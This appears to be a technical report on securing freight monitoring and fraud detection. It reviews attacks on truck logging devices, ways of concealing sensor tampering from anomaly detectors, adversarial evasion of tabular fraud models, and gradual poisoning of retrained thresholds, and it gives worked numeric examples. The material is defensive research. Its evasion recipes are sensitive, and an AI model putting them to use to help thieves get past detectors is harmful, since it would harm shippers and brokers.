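A truck's electronic logging device collects speed, mileage and engine hours from the truck's internal network. Jepson, Chatterjee and Daily (2024), in *Commercial Vehicle Electronic Logging Device Security*, examined a common logging device that left its wireless connections on, with weak passwords or none, and accepted new software without verifying who had written it. They replaced the device's software wirelessly while driving a car beside a research truck on an empty runway. The device then sent false messages over the truck's network that made the truck slow down. An attacker with the same access could alter the data the device reports.

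The problem probably affects more than one make. Jepson and colleagues found that many of the roughly 880 devices then on the US register were rebranded copies of a few tens of models. An attacker who can send messages on the network might also feed false data to a second device that reads from it, so the broker shouldn't count the truck's odometer and its logging device as two independent sources.

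Recommended protections include a different password for each device, signed software, and removing any function that lets a device send arbitrary messages to the truck. A fleet can also fit a gateway that filters traffic between the device and the truck. Many newer trucks have one built in, but some attacks get past it by using message types it must let through.

### Logs edited by the provider

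Road transport provides more evidence of falsification by companies that run logging services. In May 2026 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration removed 12 logging devices from its register. CCJ's *FMCSA pulls another dozen ELDs from registry* (2026) reports that two of them shared an address and owner with a device used at a 200-truck fleet. Drivers there had stated under oath that an on-demand editing service routinely gave them extra hours. *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device Lisst* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that the agency removed another 133 devices in November, its largest single removal. In *Cracking down on fraud*, Garner-Bunch (2026) describes a driver showing the head of the agency how a provider can reset his records.

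These cases concern working hours rather than theft, but a provider that edits hours on request could presumably edit positions too, and the broker may be relying on the logging device to check the positions reported by the driver's phone.

Manufacturers certify their own devices. *How ATA Wants to Fix ELD Certification* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that the American Trucking Associations, the industry's main lobby group, want independent certification and closer oversight of providers. In the meantime, the broker can check that a carrier's device is still on the register and look for tampering citations. *ELD Tampering Associated With Higher Crash Rates and Out of Service Rates* (Lockridge, 2026) describes an inspectors' study that estimated a 55.7% higher crash rate among carriers cited for tampering. This is only an association and doesn't concern theft, but a citation is reason enough not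 to use that carrier's log as a second source.

### Three readings that should agree

A small example shows how much depends on the number of readings an attacker controls. Suppose the trailer reports the temperature of the air returning to the refrigeration unit, of a probe between the pallets, and of the air leaving the unit. On honest trips the three rise and fall together. The detector standardises each one, so that 0 is its usual value and 1 is one standard deviation above it. It then projects the three readings onto their common value, the mean $m$, and adds up the squared differences:

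$$E = (x_1-m)^2 + (x_2-m)^2 + (x_3-m)^2$$

The alarm sounds when $E$ exceeds 4.

Now suppose someone leaves the doors open. The return air and the cargo probe both rise to 3, while the unit keeps blowing air at 0. The readings $(3, 3, 0)$ have a mean of 2, so $E = 1 + 1 + 4 = 6$ and the alarm sounds.

An attacker who controls only the cargo probe does best by reporting 1.5, halfway between the other two readings. The error falls to $2.25 + 0 + 2.25 = 4.5$, which still sets off the alarm. An attacker who controls both raised readings can report $(0, 0, 0)$, which reduces the error to zero.

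The margin in the first case is small. If the broker increased the threshold to 5 to reduce false alarms, an attacker would need to control only one raised reading.

The outgoing air sensor needs protection too, even though its reading is normal. An attacker who controls only that sensor can report 3, which also makes the error zero because the whole trailer then appears equally warm. A separate limit of 2 on the mean would detect this attack. To bring $E$ down to 4, the attacker has to report at least 0.55, which puts the mean at 2.18 or higher. If the mean on trips without tampering is roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the limit would also flag about 2% of readings from those trips.

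The broker should count how many readings one person can change, not how many sensors the trailer has. If three probes are wired to one controller that signs all their readings with one key, someone who takes over the controller can falsify all three readings. Each probe should have its own wiring and key.

Moving only the cargo probe to separate equipment, such as the hidden tracker, still leaves this detector open to spoofing. An attacker who controlled the other two readings could report 0.6 for both, giving $(0.6, 3, 0.6)$, with an error of 3.84 and a mean of 1.4, and neither rule would raise an alarm. The cargo probe would still read 3, so the broker could catch the event by setting a separate limit for that probe.

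Radio interference can also affect several sensors at once, even if they are wired separately. In a shielded test chamber, Tu and colleagues shifted two probes by similar amounts at the same time, although one was behind an internal metal panel. If refrigeration failed and all three readings rose to 3, a common offset of −3 would bring them back to zero. Putting the sensors farther apart and using different types should make a common offset harder to produce.

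### Concealment in water plants

Industrial plants have many more sensors than a trailer. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2020) measured how many of them an attacker needs to control, using data from two water systems. One was a simulation with 43 readings every 15 minutes, covering a year of normal operation and 14 attacks. The other was a real test plant in Singapore with 82 sensors reporting every second, covering 14 days of normal operation and 15 attacks.

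The main detector was an autoencoder trained only on normal data. It raised an alarm when the average squared reconstruction error over a short window passed a fixed limit. Before any concealment, its recall (the share of attack-period readings it flagged) was 0.60 in the simulation and 0.68 in the real plant, with a false-alarm rate of 1% in both.

The researchers then tried to hide the same attacks in three ways. In a replay, the attacker substitutes readings recorded at the same time of day on an earlier date. An informed attacker, who has a copy of the detector and knows its threshold, finds the reading with the largest error, tries other values from its normal range, and repeats this until the score is below the threshold. An uninformed attacker, who knows only the general type of detector, records normal traffic, trains another autoencoder on it, and passes the suspicious readings through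 that model to make them look normal.

In the real plant, recall changed as follows:

| Sensors controlled, of 82 | Replay | Informed attacker | Uninformed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| 70 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| 40 | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| 15 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

An informed attacker who controlled four sensors cut recall from 0.68 to 0.12. For each attack, the researchers picked the most useful sensors to change, which favours the attacker. But recall was also 0.12 when the attacker controlled only the sensors attached to one of the plant's controllers, a more realistic restriction. Recall fell less in the simulated system. When the attacker controlled four of its 43 readings, recall fell from 0.60 to 0.35 if the attacker was informed and to 0.49 if not.

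Partial replay often made attacks easier to detect because the old readings did not match the current ones. Replaying 25 of the 43 simulated readings raised the detector's recall to 0.94. Erba and colleagues conclude that replay fails unless the attacker controls about 95% of the readings, but in their results from the real plant, replaying between four and ten sensors lowered recall, to as low as 0.44.

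The top row of the table may be the most relevant to trailers because they have so few sensors. If one modem sends every reading, a thief who controls it can replay earlier readings from all the sensors without knowing anything about the detector. The recording would still have to fit the current trip, with the doors opening only at plausible stops. A dishonest carrier would also have plenty of data for the uninformed attack. In the simulation, that attack reduced the detector's recall to 0.22 on average even when trained on 5% of the normal year, about 18 days.

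The researchers also tested live concealment in the real plant, giving the attacker control of all the sensors that the detector used. The detector caught four of five physical manipulations without concealment, and none when either the informed or the uninformed attacker concealed them. The detectors in this study date from 2017 and 2018, so the study's recall figures are weak evidence of how a product on sale today would perform.

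### Newer detectors under attack

Recent detectors are still vulnerable. In *Fortifying Time Series*, Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026) used full knowledge of a modern detector to attack it with small changes to both the values and their timing. They limited the changes using dynamic time warping, a distance measure that lines up two series before comparing them, so a peak that arrives slightly late counts as almost the same peak.

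| Data | F1 before the attack | F1 under attack | F1 under attack, with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft telemetry | 0.896 | 0.694 | 0.784 |
| Server measurements | 0.575 | 0.253 | 0.464 |
| Water data | 0.516 | 0.240 | 0.525 |
| A single-sensor series | 0.682 | 0.084 | 0.948 |

The defence makes 1,000 copies of each stretch of readings, adds different random noise to each, cleans up the copies and uses the median of the detector's scores for them. A small change to the original readings moves the median only slightly, so the researchers could calculate a size below which no change can reverse the detector's decision. The method works with existing models without retraining them.

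The guarantee covers much less than the scores in the table suggest. On the water data the average radius was 0.07, while the attacks could make changes of up to 1.0, so the good results under attack were measured in tests and are not covered by the guarantee. The defence also reduced some scores when there was no attack. With another detector on the same water data, F1 fell from 0.778 to 0.550. All these F1 scores are generous because they count a whole event as caught if the detector flags any reading in it.

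A guarantee against small changes has limited value in freight, where an attacker who controls the modem can replace 9 °C with 1 °C.

*ARTA* (2026) trains the detector together with a second model, which searches for the smallest disturbances that raise the anomaly score. The detector learns to keep its score stable under those disturbances, and its performance falls more slowly than other methods' as noise increases. Erba and colleagues argued that a defender could not train against concealment without examples of attacks. *ARTA* doesn't really refute this, because it trains against changes that raise the score, whereas a thief hiding an event has to lower it. It may therefore be more useful against alarm flooding than against evasion.

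### Signatures and seals

Better models can't recover a true reading that never reaches them, so the broker also needs protection for the readings themselves. The options cover different attacks:

| Falsification | Readings signed by the controller | Seals | Commanded cooling change | Logger in the cargo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe moved into ice | Misses it | Expose it if they cover the mounting | Exposes it | Exposes it |
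| Radio offset on the unit's own sensor | Miss it | Miss it | Misses it | Exposes it if out of range |
| False readings sent by the modem | Expose it | Miss it | Exposes it unless the attacker sees the command | Exposes it |
| Log edited by the provider | Expose it if the broker has the signed originals | Miss it | Misses it | Exposes it |

A controller can sign temperatures just as a tracker signs positions. The signature protects a reading only from the point where the device holding the key signs it. Most probes are simple components on a wire and cannot sign, so the refrigeration unit's controller is usually the first device that can. If only the modem signs, an attacker can change a reading on the vehicle's network before it reaches the modem, and the modem will sign the false value.

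The broker should verify the signatures immediately before the detector scores the readings. Erba and colleagues note that full authentication would eventually prevent their attack inside the plant, although it would impair normal operations to some extent. They add that an attacker could instead break into the computer that runs the detector. If the broker checked signatures only at the edge of its network, it would miss changes made on that computer.

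Numbered seals can cover the probe's mounting and the controller's case. The shipper photographs them at loading, and the receiver compares the numbers at delivery. A broken seal shows that someone touched the equipment, but not which readings are false. Legitimate repairs on the road also break seals. A case switch like the one on a tracker gives an earlier warning, unless the attacker also controls the modem.

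Radio interference leaves no physical trace. Tu and colleagues propose a small circuit beside the amplifier that detects signals in the vulnerable range and, when it finds one, marks the temperature reading as unreliable. Their prototype detected a transmitter three metres away. A buyer could ask the maker of a refrigeration unit whether the unit has a similar safeguard and what interference tests its temperature sensor has passed.

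### Commanding a cooling change

Active checks change something in the trailer and test whether the readings respond. For example, the broker's software could raise the set point from 1 °C to 2 °C for 20 minutes. The air leaving the unit should warm first, then the air returning to it. Readings from a probe in a box of ice would hardly change, and readings replayed from last week's trip would not respond to the new set point.

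The check is stronger if the software changes the set point at random. Suppose that at ten irregular times it chooses, with equal odds, whether to make a change. If the response is always clear, an earlier recording matches all ten results with a probability of $(1/2)^{10}$, or about one in a thousand. The water-plant experiments assumed that the control system never sent test commands, so they don't show how well concealment would work against this defence.

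Someone who controls the modem may see the command and fake the expected response. The check also misses a constant offset added by radio, because the one-degree change still appears in the readings. Defrosting or an open door can hide a genuine response, so the broker should repeat a failed check before calling the driver.

The change must stay within the shipper's specified temperature range. Lowering the set point could freeze the salad, so a brief increase is safer. The broker would also need the carrier's permission and a login that can control the unit. A thief who stole that login could spoil the load, and for one truckload of salad, this risk may outweigh the benefit. A carrier that already controls its units remotely is better placed to run the check.

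### Loggers read at delivery

An independent logger is a small battery-powered thermometer that the shipper packs among the goods. It stores its readings until somebody collects them at the destination. If it has no connection to the carrier's equipment, neither a stolen fleet login nor a compromised modem can change its record.

The receiver should read the logger directly, before the driver handles it, and send the file to the shipper. Otherwise the driver could swap the logger or leave it in a cool box. The logger's serial number should match the one the shipper recorded at loading, and its clock should be right so that its readings line up with the refrigeration unit's log. Small differences are normal because the unit measures air and the logger sits between pallets. But if the logger shows 7 °C for six hours while the unit's log shows 1 °C, the receiver should hold the salad until a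 qualified person has assessed it.

Radio interference can falsify a logger's readings even if the logger is independent of the network. Tu and colleagues tested two stand-alone thermometers of a kind used to monitor vaccines and, from half a metre away, made one of them show 49 °C or 20 °C when the true temperature was 26 °C. Two loggers at opposite ends of the trailer would be a better check than two in the same pallet, since a small transmitter near one would probably have much less effect on the other.

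A logger's record also comes too late to save the load, and the logger may never be recovered if a thief takes the trailer. For valuable refrigerated goods, the shipper can connect a cargo probe to the hidden tracker and keep a separate logger to be read at delivery. The tracker can then warn the dispatcher during the trip, and the logger still has a record if someone finds or jams the tracker.

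## Testing fraud models against altered transactions

No instrument can check whether a bid for a load is honest, the way a second thermometer can check a temperature reading. A broker's fraud model scores each booking from a handful of fields, some of which a thief can set. To test how easily a thief could get past the model, the broker can alter known frauds and count how many the model then passes. That count depends heavily on which alterations the test allows.

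### Why a booking differs from an image

Researchers first studied evasion mainly on images. A typical attack changes every pixel slightly, within a limit such as

$$\lVert x'-x \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

where $x$ is the original image, $x'$ the altered one and $\varepsilon$ the largest change allowed to any pixel. If $\varepsilon$ is small, the two images look alike and still show the same object.

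The fields of a booking have no common scale. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, give the example of a $200 payment from an Android phone. There is no way to tell whether switching to an iPhone is a small change. The fraudster cares about the cost of the switch and the gain if the payment goes through, not the size of the change.

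Investigators of card fraud see only the few payments that the system flags, as Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues point out in *FRAUD-RLA* (2025). An alteration that avoids being flagged therefore doesn't need to be subtle. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2021) looked for alterations that would get past both the model and a human operator. Freight falls between these two cases, because a broker's staff handle many bookings themselves and may question an absurd bid even if the system doesn't flag it.

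An altered booking must be possible. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning via a Systematic Literature Review* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) examines 53 studies and describes three conditions. The attacker can change only the fields within their reach. Each value must have the right type and range, so a trailer cannot be 60% refrigerated and 40% flatbed. Fields that depend on one another, such as price, distance and price per mile, must still agree. For theft, the booking must also still put the goods in the thief's hands, which rules out making it look honest by really sending the salad to Denver.

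Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Foe for Fraud*, ran a test without these conditions. They attacked a model trained on a card payment data set in which the publisher had replaced most fields with 28 abstract components to protect customers. Their attack shifted every component by about 2.2 and cut recall from 0.92 to 0.56. But a fraudster can edit only the payment details behind the components, and the data set does not contain those details. The result shows that the model is sensitive to changes in its inputs, but not that any real payment would evade it.

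### How validity changes the count

Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, measured how much these conditions matter by running the same attacks under different rules. They used four public data sets and three kinds of model: a small neural network, XGBoost (a form of gradient-boosted trees), and an ensemble that averages the fraud probabilities from those two and a simpler statistical model. They took a tenth of each data set and kept a fifth of that for testing. The counts below are averages of three runs, so they are not whole numbers.

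The main attack requires full access to the neural network. It calculates which change to each field would most mislead the network, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats this ten times. No numerical field can change by more than a tenth of its standard deviation.

Zeng and colleagues compared three protocols. In the first, the attack may produce any record, valid or not. The second runs the same attack and then discards the invalid records. The third builds validity into the attack by repairing the record after every step. On the loan data, for example, the repair recalculates the monthly instalment from

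$$\text{instalment} = \frac{L\,r(1+r)^t}{(1+r)^t-1}$$

where $L$ is the loan amount, $r$ the monthly interest rate and $t$ the number of months. On the payment data, it makes sure that each card has exactly one type. The researchers ran this third protocol both with and without editing limits, which freeze the fields an attacker could not change. A borrower can choose the loan amount and state an income, for instance, but cannot edit a credit bureau's records.

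The last three columns count the altered records that were valid and changed the network's decision.

| Data set | Records | Fraud or default | Invalid records discarded afterwards | Validity built in | Editing limits added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 1,340,968 | 20.0% | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS online payments | 590,540 | 3.5% | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov simulated card payments | 1,296,675 | 0.6% | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |
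| Anonymised card payments | 284,807 | 0.17% | 0 | Not run | Not run |

On the loan data, the network fails on 2,832.3 loans when the attack follows the validity rules from the start. When the attack is unrestricted and invalid records are discarded afterwards, only 3.7 valid successes remain among roughly 27,000 test loans, which makes the same network look almost safe. The unrestricted attack produced mostly impossible loans, and discarding them doesn't reveal the valid alterations that a more careful attacker would have tried.

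Editing limits had opposite effects on the loan and IEEE-CIS payment data, and the share of successes that were valid helps explain why. With validity built in but no editing limits, 73% of the successes on the loan data were valid, which implies about 2,830 successes in total. Adding the limits barely changed that total and made every success valid. The attack evidently did not need the fields that the limits froze, and changing them had presumably broken rules that the repair step did not cover, such as that a borrower cannot have more open accounts than total accounts. On IEEE-CIS, the limits cut total successes from about 198 to 4.3, so the attack depended on the frozen fields. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the risk depends on how much the fields an attacker can edit overlap with those the model relies on.

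These counts include honest borrowers whom the model newly rejects as well as defaulters whom it newly accepts, so they overstate evasion. To measure evasion, a broker would need to count only the frauds that the model accepts.

Limiting the attack to small steps may also understate what a fraudster could do. The model stores a card type as a 1 for the true type and a 0 for each alternative. If each number can move by only 0.1, the true type still has the highest value, 0.9, and the repair step restores it. As described, the attack cannot replace one card type with another, though a real fraudster could use a different card. Kireev and colleagues allowed such switches on the same IEEE-CIS data. Their attacker could change only the card type, the email domain and the type of device, each at a price. Averaged over three models, the attack still succeeded on 45% of correctly classified payments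 with a budget of $10, and on 68% with no limit. The two studies trained different models, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they give a broker reason not to treat 4.3 as a ceiling.

Zeng and colleagues built validity into the attack only for the neural network, because their main attack cannot run on trees. They tested XGBoost with Square Attack, which tries random changes and observes the model's output, and discarded invalid records afterwards. On IEEE-CIS, the neural network was the most robust of the three models when invalid records were included and the least robust when they were excluded. The second ranking is weak evidence because the attack barely changed the network's PR-AUC, from 0.433 to 0.432. Testing with one attack method is also not enough. On the anonymised card payments, XGBoost kept a PR-AUC of 0.774 under Square Attack, but a partial run of HopSkipJump reduced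 it to 0.002. A broker who uses boosted trees would need to test them with an attack that keeps records valid to know how they perform under attack.

### Training on altered frauds

Adversarial training adds altered records to the training data. The developer attacks the model during training, gives the altered records their correct labels, and adjusts the model to classify them properly. In symbols, training looks for model parameters $\theta$ that solve

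$$\min_\theta\ \max_{x'}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x'),\,y\big) \quad \text{with } \text{cost}(x,x')\le B$$

where $\ell$ measures the model's error, $y$ is the correct label and $B$ is the attacker's assumed budget.

Zeng and colleagues compared this with two other defences. One clips any value more than three standard deviations from the mean, and the other replaces the neural network with the ensemble. The table shows PR-AUC under attacks that obey validity and editing limits, except on the anonymised data, where those limits were not applied.

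| Data set | No defence | Adversarial training | Clipping | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |
| Anonymised card payments | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |

The gain on the loan data is large. When one loan in five defaults, a random ranking scores about 0.20 and the worst possible ranking about 0.11. The undefended network scored close to that minimum under attack, which means it ranked nearly every defaulter below nearly everyone who repaid. Adversarial training brought the score back to about 0.308, the level the ordinary network reached without an attack. But training and testing used the same kind of attack and step size, so the gain may be smaller against a different attacker. The anonymised data are a poor guide to any defence, because each test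 set contained only about ten frauds.

Clipping failed because the attack moves a value by at most a tenth of a standard deviation, so it rarely relies on values extreme enough to clip. Clipping probably also removed useful evidence, such as unusually large payments, which would explain the lower scores on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov. A freight broker who caps extreme prices before scoring might lose the same kind of evidence.

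Adversarial training also depends on how well the defender estimates the attacker's budget. Kireev and colleagues found that it worked when the estimate was good, but left large profits to an attacker who could spend much more. They also tried setting the budget separately for each record, according to what the fraud would earn. This helped against both profit-seeking attackers and those with a fixed budget. On a set of home-loan applications, training for a fixed budget did little against profit-seeking attackers, and at some settings it increased their profit. For freight, this suggests assuming a much larger budget for a $10 million server rack than for a load of salad.

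### A fraudster who learns from refusals

Most card thieves can neither see inside the bank's model nor send it thousands of practice payments. Lunghi and colleagues designed an attack for this situation. They divide a payment into

$$x = \langle x_c,\ x_k,\ x_u \rangle$$

where the fraudster controls $x_c$ (such as the amount), knows but cannot change $x_k$ (such as the card's details), and neither knows nor controls $x_u$ (such as the card's past payments). The attack, FRAUD-RLA, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. It reads $x_k$, draws values for $x_c$ from a probability distribution, and submits the payment. The reward is 1 if the payment passes and 0 if the bank blocks it. After each result, the program adjusts the distribution to favour values that passed. Every attempt is a real fraud on another card, so long experiments are expensive.

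The FRAUD-RLA attack needs no training data. Lunghi and colleagues compared it with mimicry, in which the fraudster has a sample of ordinary payments and imitates them. They tested both attacks against a neural network and a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote), each combined with a rule that rejected extreme values. The table gives results on simulated payments, with FRAUD-RLA's average success over its first 300 and first 4,000 frauds.

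| Fields the fraudster controls | Mimicry, forest | FRAUD-RLA, forest | Mimicry, network | FRAUD-RLA, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.86 | 0.15, then 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.72, then 0.89 |
| All but the terminal's history | 0.58 | 0.13, then 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.62, then 0.91 |
| Neither the customer's nor the terminal's history | 0.26 | 0.24, then 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.79, then 0.97 |

The terminal is the device or website that takes the payment. Without an attack, the two models had almost the same recall, 0.82 for the forest and 0.81 for the network. Under attack, when both histories were out of reach, the forest missed little more than the 18% of frauds it already missed, while the network missed nearly all of them. The bank would not have seen this difference in an ordinary test of recall.

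These results come from data that was half fraud and a model that stayed fixed during the attack. Lunghi and colleagues also left out categories and delayed decisions, and say that the attack is not ready for use against a real system. A freight thief would learn more slowly, since a broker may refuse a bid because another carrier was cheaper, and the thief couldn't tell this from a rejection by the fraud model. But a broker who tells rejected carriers which check they failed would make the thief's task much easier.

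### Cheap attacks and mined rules

An attacker needs rules for what makes an altered record valid. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) extracts them automatically from existing data by finding combinations of values that almost never occur together and treating these as forbidden. It then attacks in two stages. The first changes fields within their allowed types and ranges, moving each number by at most a thirtieth of its range, and tries to change as few fields as possible. The second uses a logic solver to adjust the record until it obeys the extracted rules. Successful attacks changed 15–30% of the fields on average.

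The attack requires full access to a neural network and a sample of data to mine for the rules. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested it on data about phishing websites, bank marketing and census incomes, but not on fraud. It found valid evasions more often than earlier attacks that had access to the same rules. With an older type of rule, it succeeded on 87.6% of phishing records, compared with at most 60% in earlier work. That work had concluded that such rules make evasion much harder, but, as in the loan results, the model had looked safer because the earlier attack was weak.

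The researchers then tried to make the alterations to 11 real phishing pages by hand, and up to about 55% evaded the detector. Following the mined rules worked no better than simply changing only a few fields, because the rules missed subtle relationships between types of link. On the bank data, the chosen rules accepted 88.3% of genuine records and rejected 75.1% of records the researchers had deliberately made inconsistent. A broker already knows most of the rules for a booking and should write those down first. Mining could then suggest any the broker forgot.

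*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) describes another tool, which repairs categories, rounds values that should be whole numbers, and gives less weight to alterations that are invalid or very large. The paper's example is a network-intrusion detector. In freight, a large change may be easy to make. A thief who takes over an old account can change the carrier's apparent age from two days to ten years in one step.

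### Customs, invoices and freight

None of these tests used freight bookings. The nearest models and attacks come from customs and accounting. *GraphFC* (2023) presents a model that predicts which importers have understated the value of their goods and how much revenue an inspection would raise. It uses the importer's identity and the tariff code of the goods, among other fields. An importer could try to evade such a model by declaring a different code, but the code would have to fit the goods if an inspector opened the container. Published attacks on customs models seem scarce.

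*Adversarial Learning of Deepfakes in Accounting* (Schreyer, Reimer and colleagues, 2019) considers an employee who can write to a company's accounts. The employee trains a type of autoencoder on real entries, including invoice postings, and uses it to generate false ones that look ordinary. The false entries can replace a suspicious one, for example to hide an invoice that avoided an approval limit, or surround it so that it no longer looks isolated. Surrounding it would be a problem for an isolation forest, which can mistake a cluster of similar frauds for normal business. A dishonest carrier might get the same effect by making a series of harmless bookings on an unusual route before stealing a load there.

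### Testing one freight booking

A broker can apply the same principles to a booking for the Salinas load. The broker first uses the earlier table of attackers to decide what each kind of thief can edit. Here one thief has registered a new carrier, and the other has taken over an honest carrier's account.

| Field | Thief with a new carrier | Thief in an honest carrier's account | Condition for a valid test |
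|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Fixed for this load | Fixed for this load | Matches the two addresses |
| Weight | Fixed by the shipper | Fixed by the shipper | Within the trailer's limit |
| Price | Editable through the bid | Editable through the bid | Low enough to win the load |
| Price per mile | Linked | Linked | Equals price divided by distance |
| Hours from booking to pickup | Editable by bidding earlier | Editable by bidding earlier | The load is already on offer |
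| Carrier's age | Increases only with time | Set to the honest carrier's age | Matches the registration date |
| Days since a contact change | Increases only with time | Depends on when the thief changes the number | The broker's call still reaches the thief |

A load's distance and weight are fixed once the thief has chosen it, but the thief can first look for a load that the model is unlikely to flag. A second version of the test should therefore let the simulated thief choose from all the loads on offer that day.

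Suppose a simple fraud model calculates

$$f = -2 + 3A + 3C + H + 2\max(0,\ 2.50-m), \qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-f}}$$

where $A=1$ if the carrier is less than a year old, $C=1$ if its contact details changed in the last 30 days, $H=1$ if it booked within four hours of pickup, and $m$ is the price in dollars per mile. All other values of $A$, $C$ and $H$ are 0. The model flags a booking when $p$ exceeds 0.5.

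The thief with the new carrier bids $2,400 for the 1,200-mile trip, three hours before pickup. That is $2.00 a mile, so $f = -2+3+0+1+1 = 3$ and $p$ is 0.95. In a valid test, the thief raises the bid to $3,000, which also raises $m$ to 2.50, and books a day earlier. This lowers $f$ to 1 and $p$ to 0.73, and the model still flags the booking. A careless test might raise $m$ without changing the price, or make the carrier ten years old.

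The thief using the honest carrier's account books as a long-established carrier but has just changed its telephone number. The original score is again 0.95, and the same two edits reduce it to 0.73. If the thief keeps the old number, $p$ falls to 0.12 and the booking passes, but the honest carrier answers when the broker calls to confirm. The thief could instead change the number and wait 31 days, which also gives 0.12, but the honest carrier then has a month to notice. The model and the telephone call together are much harder to evade than either alone.

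A real model has too many fields for anyone to try the edits by hand, so the broker needs a search program. The program should change the raw entries, such as the bid and the booking time, and then run the broker's usual software to recalculate every linked field. That keeps price, distance and price per mile consistent without a separate repair step. Kireev and colleagues' search works with trees as well as neural networks because it needs only the model's score. At each step it chooses the edit with the highest value of

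$$\frac{p_{\text{before}}-p_{\text{after}}}{\text{cost of the edit}}$$

and it stops when the booking passes or the budget runs out. Costs can be rough estimates, such as the price of an old carrier registration or the risk of a month's delay. Edits that cost nothing, such as an earlier bid, should come first.

The test should start from confirmed frauds that the model flags and has not trained on. If the broker has too few, it can create more by altering honest bookings to match known methods of theft, though this covers only methods the broker has thought of. It also helps to compare the planned edits with random valid edits made under the same limits. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, when they attacked two recent models that read labelled examples when making a prediction. Planned changes fooled the models more often than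 random ones in most settings. Their attack used network traffic and treated every field as editable, but the comparison would work equally well for freight. If random edits also get many frauds through, thieves may be evading the model without trying to.

The broker should report the share of frauds that pass and their typical cost separately for each kind of thief. It should also report the number of attempts, because an attack that works only after 4,000 refusals is much less worrying than one that works on the first bid.

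### Relying on fields the thief cannot edit

One way to limit evasion is to make the model rely on fields the thief cannot control. Lunghi and colleagues say they are studying how to train fraud models that favour such fields. Mimicry's success against their forest fell from 0.86 to 0.26 when both histories were out of the thief's reach, which illustrates the possible benefit. But FRAUD-RLA still defeated the neural network, which had the same histories. Supplying a protected field is therefore not enough, because the model may give it too little weight.

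The strictest version removes every editable field from the model. An attacker limited to those fields then cannot change the score, but the model may lose accuracy. Kireev and colleagues tried this on three data sets. On IEEE-CIS, blanking three editable fields reduced accuracy from 0.755 to 0.685. On the home-loan applications, where they treated 28 of 33 fields as editable, accuracy fell from 0.680 to 0.556. Guessing gives 0.50 on both. For detecting automated Twitter accounts, where guessing gives 0.57, accuracy fell only from 0.775 to 0.773. Such a model is easy to train, so a broker can easily measure the loss in accuracy.

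Account takeover weakens this defence because it puts more fields within the attacker's reach. Age and past routes are strong evidence against a newly registered carrier, but a thief in an honest carrier's account has that carrier's age and can read its emails to learn which routes would look normal. In the closest of Lunghi and colleagues' tests, where the fraudster controls the customer's history but not the terminal's, mimicry's success against the forest was 0.58 instead of 0.26. The comparison is loose because a hijacker acquires a real history instead of inventing one, but takeover probably makes mimicry more successful in freight too.

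Removing every field that this thief could influence would leave little more than distance and weight, which are nearly useless for detecting fraud. The broker should instead look for records that the thief cannot change with the carrier's logins. These include the telephone number the broker saved from an earlier load, the date the broker first saw a new number, and any previous shipper's record of which truck and driver arrived. A thief can work around some of these, but only by waiting or recruiting someone else.

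The contact-change field also depends on how the broker confirms bookings. If staff confirm only by email, a thief who controls the carrier's email doesn't have to change the telephone number, so the field stays at its normal value. If staff always call the saved number, the thief has to change it or risk discovery. The broker should therefore call the saved number even when the fraud model gives the booking a low score.

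## Retraining without learning from falsified data

A model that works well in July can be out of date by December. In winter much of the lettuce harvest moves from Salinas to the Arizona desert, so the broker's trucks leave from different yards and take different roads. New customers bring new delivery hours, and a busy warehouse may keep drivers waiting for an hour. A model trained on the summer's trips would flag many of these changes. *METANOIA* (Ying, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) attributes the many false alarms from computer-intrusion detectors that learn only once to similar changes.

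Firms therefore retrain their models. *Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection* (2026) lists the usual methods, which include training afresh on recent data and updating the existing model batch by batch. Either way, the new data come from the same devices and carriers that the model is supposed to check. One precaution is to train only on data that raised no alarm. This keeps out crude falsifications, but an attacker can stay just inside the alarm threshold, wait for the model to adjust, and then go a little further. This attack resembles slowly shifting the reported position during a single trip, but it takes place over months.

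### How far small steps can move a limit

Suppose a detector checks how long trucks stop on the Denver route. Honest stops average 20 minutes, and the alarm sounds when a stop exceeds the learned mean by more than 15 minutes, so the limit starts at 35. Each retraining moves the mean $m$ 10% of the way to the average $\bar d$ of the new data:

$$m_{\text{new}} = m + 0.1\,(\bar d - m)$$

A dishonest carrier wants the detector to accept a 60-minute stop, long enough to unload the salad at an accomplice's yard. If the carrier supplies all the new data, it reports stops of exactly 35 minutes, the longest that raise no alarm. Retraining then raises the mean by 1.5 minutes to 21.5 and the limit to 36.5. The carrier next reports stops of 36.5 minutes, and the limit keeps rising by 1.5 minutes per round. After 17 rounds it is 60.5 minutes, and the detector accepts the 60-minute stop. This takes about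 four months with weekly retraining and nearly a year and a half with monthly retraining.

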